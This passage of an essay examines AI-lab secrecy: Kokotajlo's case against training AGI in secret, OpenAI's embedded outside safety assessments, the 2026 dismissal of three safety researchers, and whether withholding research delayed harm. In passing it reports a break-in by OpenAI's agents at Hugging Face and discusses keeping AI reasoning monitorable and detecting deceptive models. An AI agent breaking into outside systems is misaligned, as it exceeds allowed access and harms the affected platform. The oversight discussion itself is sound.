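Secrecy about a whole AI system carries a further danger. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best people at every mental task. He guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before the public heard of it, and expected them to keep AGI secret for longer while they used it to build even more powerful systems.

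During that time, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was safe. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably end up with a misaligned system that they believed was aligned. If it was aligned, they would have enormous power over everyone else. He compares this with the wartime bomb project, whose leaders kept it from Congress but failed to keep it from Soviet spies.

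Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make a race between developers worse. He changed his mind when he concluded that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. His proposals include:

- publishing the test scores of a company's best internal models once they reach a set level;
- giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those models;
- publishing the company's argument that its systems are safe, and letting employees criticise it in public without approval.

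He accepts that some dangerous people would learn about new capabilities sooner under these measures. He does not want companies to release the trained models, and none of the three proposals requires them to publish a training method. A company could therefore follow his advice and still withhold an alignment result that makes training cheaper. The two aims conflict when outsiders need to know the method to judge whether the system is safe.

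One commenter doubted that openness would spread power more widely. The commenter argued that the president could take control if a company told the government about AGI, and that no reliable process exists for letting humanity as a whole decide. This is a reason to doubt the political benefit of openness, but outside researchers could still find technical faults.

### Letting outsiders in under confidentiality

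A company that can't publish its methods can invite a few outsiders to inspect them, which could restore some of the criticism that secrecy removes. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. Two months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at the company examining how well its internal tests detect deception and other misbehaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

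Some safety researchers said the arrangement fell well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge.

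The restrictions matter because outsiders often do not know what to ask for. Von Arx said that employees help assessors find their blind spots. An assessor who sees only the files and people a company has approved may check those thoroughly and still miss a problem elsewhere.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors, published in September, also include time to fix problems that assessors find before the findings are published. This follows the practice in software security and is reasonable if the delay has a fixed end. A delay would be harder to justify for a finding that has nothing to fix, such as an estimate of how quickly a company's AI is speeding up its own research. METR published a report of that kind about Anthropic in November 2026, which led some people to call for new regulation.

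### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Confidentiality rules also affect what employees feel able to say. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was.

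The three answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave separate accounts:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR while it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its rules for this unprecedented work, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood.
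- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says that he kept his managers informed, believed that senior staff supported the work, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says that she asked for the access to end, that the IT department failed to remove it, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

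They also denied giving a news outlet a story about AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the leak had damaged their efforts to agree with other companies on limits to such designs. So the dispute was about who could share what, and with whom. The three were not arguing that everything should be public, and at least one of them had practised a form of redaction.

On 9 October OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said the three had violated clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told he was fired for how he communicated with it. Balesni said he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

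The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI may have details that it cannot release without exposing the information it wants to protect, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. But the two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear, and OpenAI could help settle that by publishing its rules on working with outside safety organisations, as the letter asks.

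Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage legitimate disagreement. An employee who does not know what is allowed will probably be overcautious, and may not send an evaluator something they need. Korbak and colleagues feared that people they used to work with had already become afraid to speak. They had left by then and did not measure this, and it is hard to count people who stay silent out of fear.

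In 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers for alleged leaks (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*), and a similar dispute followed. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had only sent outside researchers a document of safety ideas for feedback, which he considered normal at the time. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised internally did not lead to his dismissal. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the 2026 dismissals show the danger of relying on companies to police themselves. Koch's organisation supports AI whistleblowers, so he writes as an advocate, but the concern doesn't depend on OpenAI having acted in bad faith.

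Many of Google DeepMind's London staff signed agreements not to disparage the company, and dozens joined an internal discussion of them, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). One employee thought the agreements were meant to intimidate people even if the company could not enforce them. Google says that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed its contracts for new staff, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports, but the older agreements remain in dispute. A ban on criticism doesn't keep dangerous methods secret, but it can stop an employee from saying that the company has misjudged which methods are dangerous.

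### Evidence that silence delayed anything

To show that withholding a result delayed a harmful advance, an organisation would need a dated record of the result and the date when someone else found it. It would also need evidence that the result made AI systems more capable once others used it, and that the delay reduced harm. IBM's disclosures about differential cryptanalysis provide both dates for that technique, but no AI organisation has published a comparable account of a withheld alignment result.

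| Case | How long the silence lasted | What the public knows about rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's closed research | Since 2018 for much of it | Nothing |
| The full GPT-2 model | Almost nine months | More than five groups replicated the work, and one released a model after six months |
| Conjecture's secret projects | Unknown | Nothing |
| DeepMind's "strategic" papers | Six months under the reported rule | Nothing, since the papers' names are not public |
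| Anthropic's first Claude model | From spring 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |

Claude is perhaps the best candidate for a case where withholding caused a real delay. Anthropic had a working chatbot in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the commercial race that followed ChatGPT might have begun a few months earlier. But Claude might also have attracted much less attention than ChatGPT did, and Anthropic was withholding a product rather than a research finding.

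No public evidence shows that withholding alignment research delayed a harmful advance. This is only weak evidence that withholding it failed, because a well-kept secret leaves few traces. Outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence is missing because the secrets were well kept or because they were worthless.

Organisations could release old results once they no longer pose a risk. MIRI, for example, abandoned its main programme in 2020, and AI has changed a lot since then. If it published its withheld notes, other researchers could look for ideas that someone later rediscovered and used to improve AI systems. They could also see how many of the results had been harmless, which would help the next organisation decide whether to withhold research by default.
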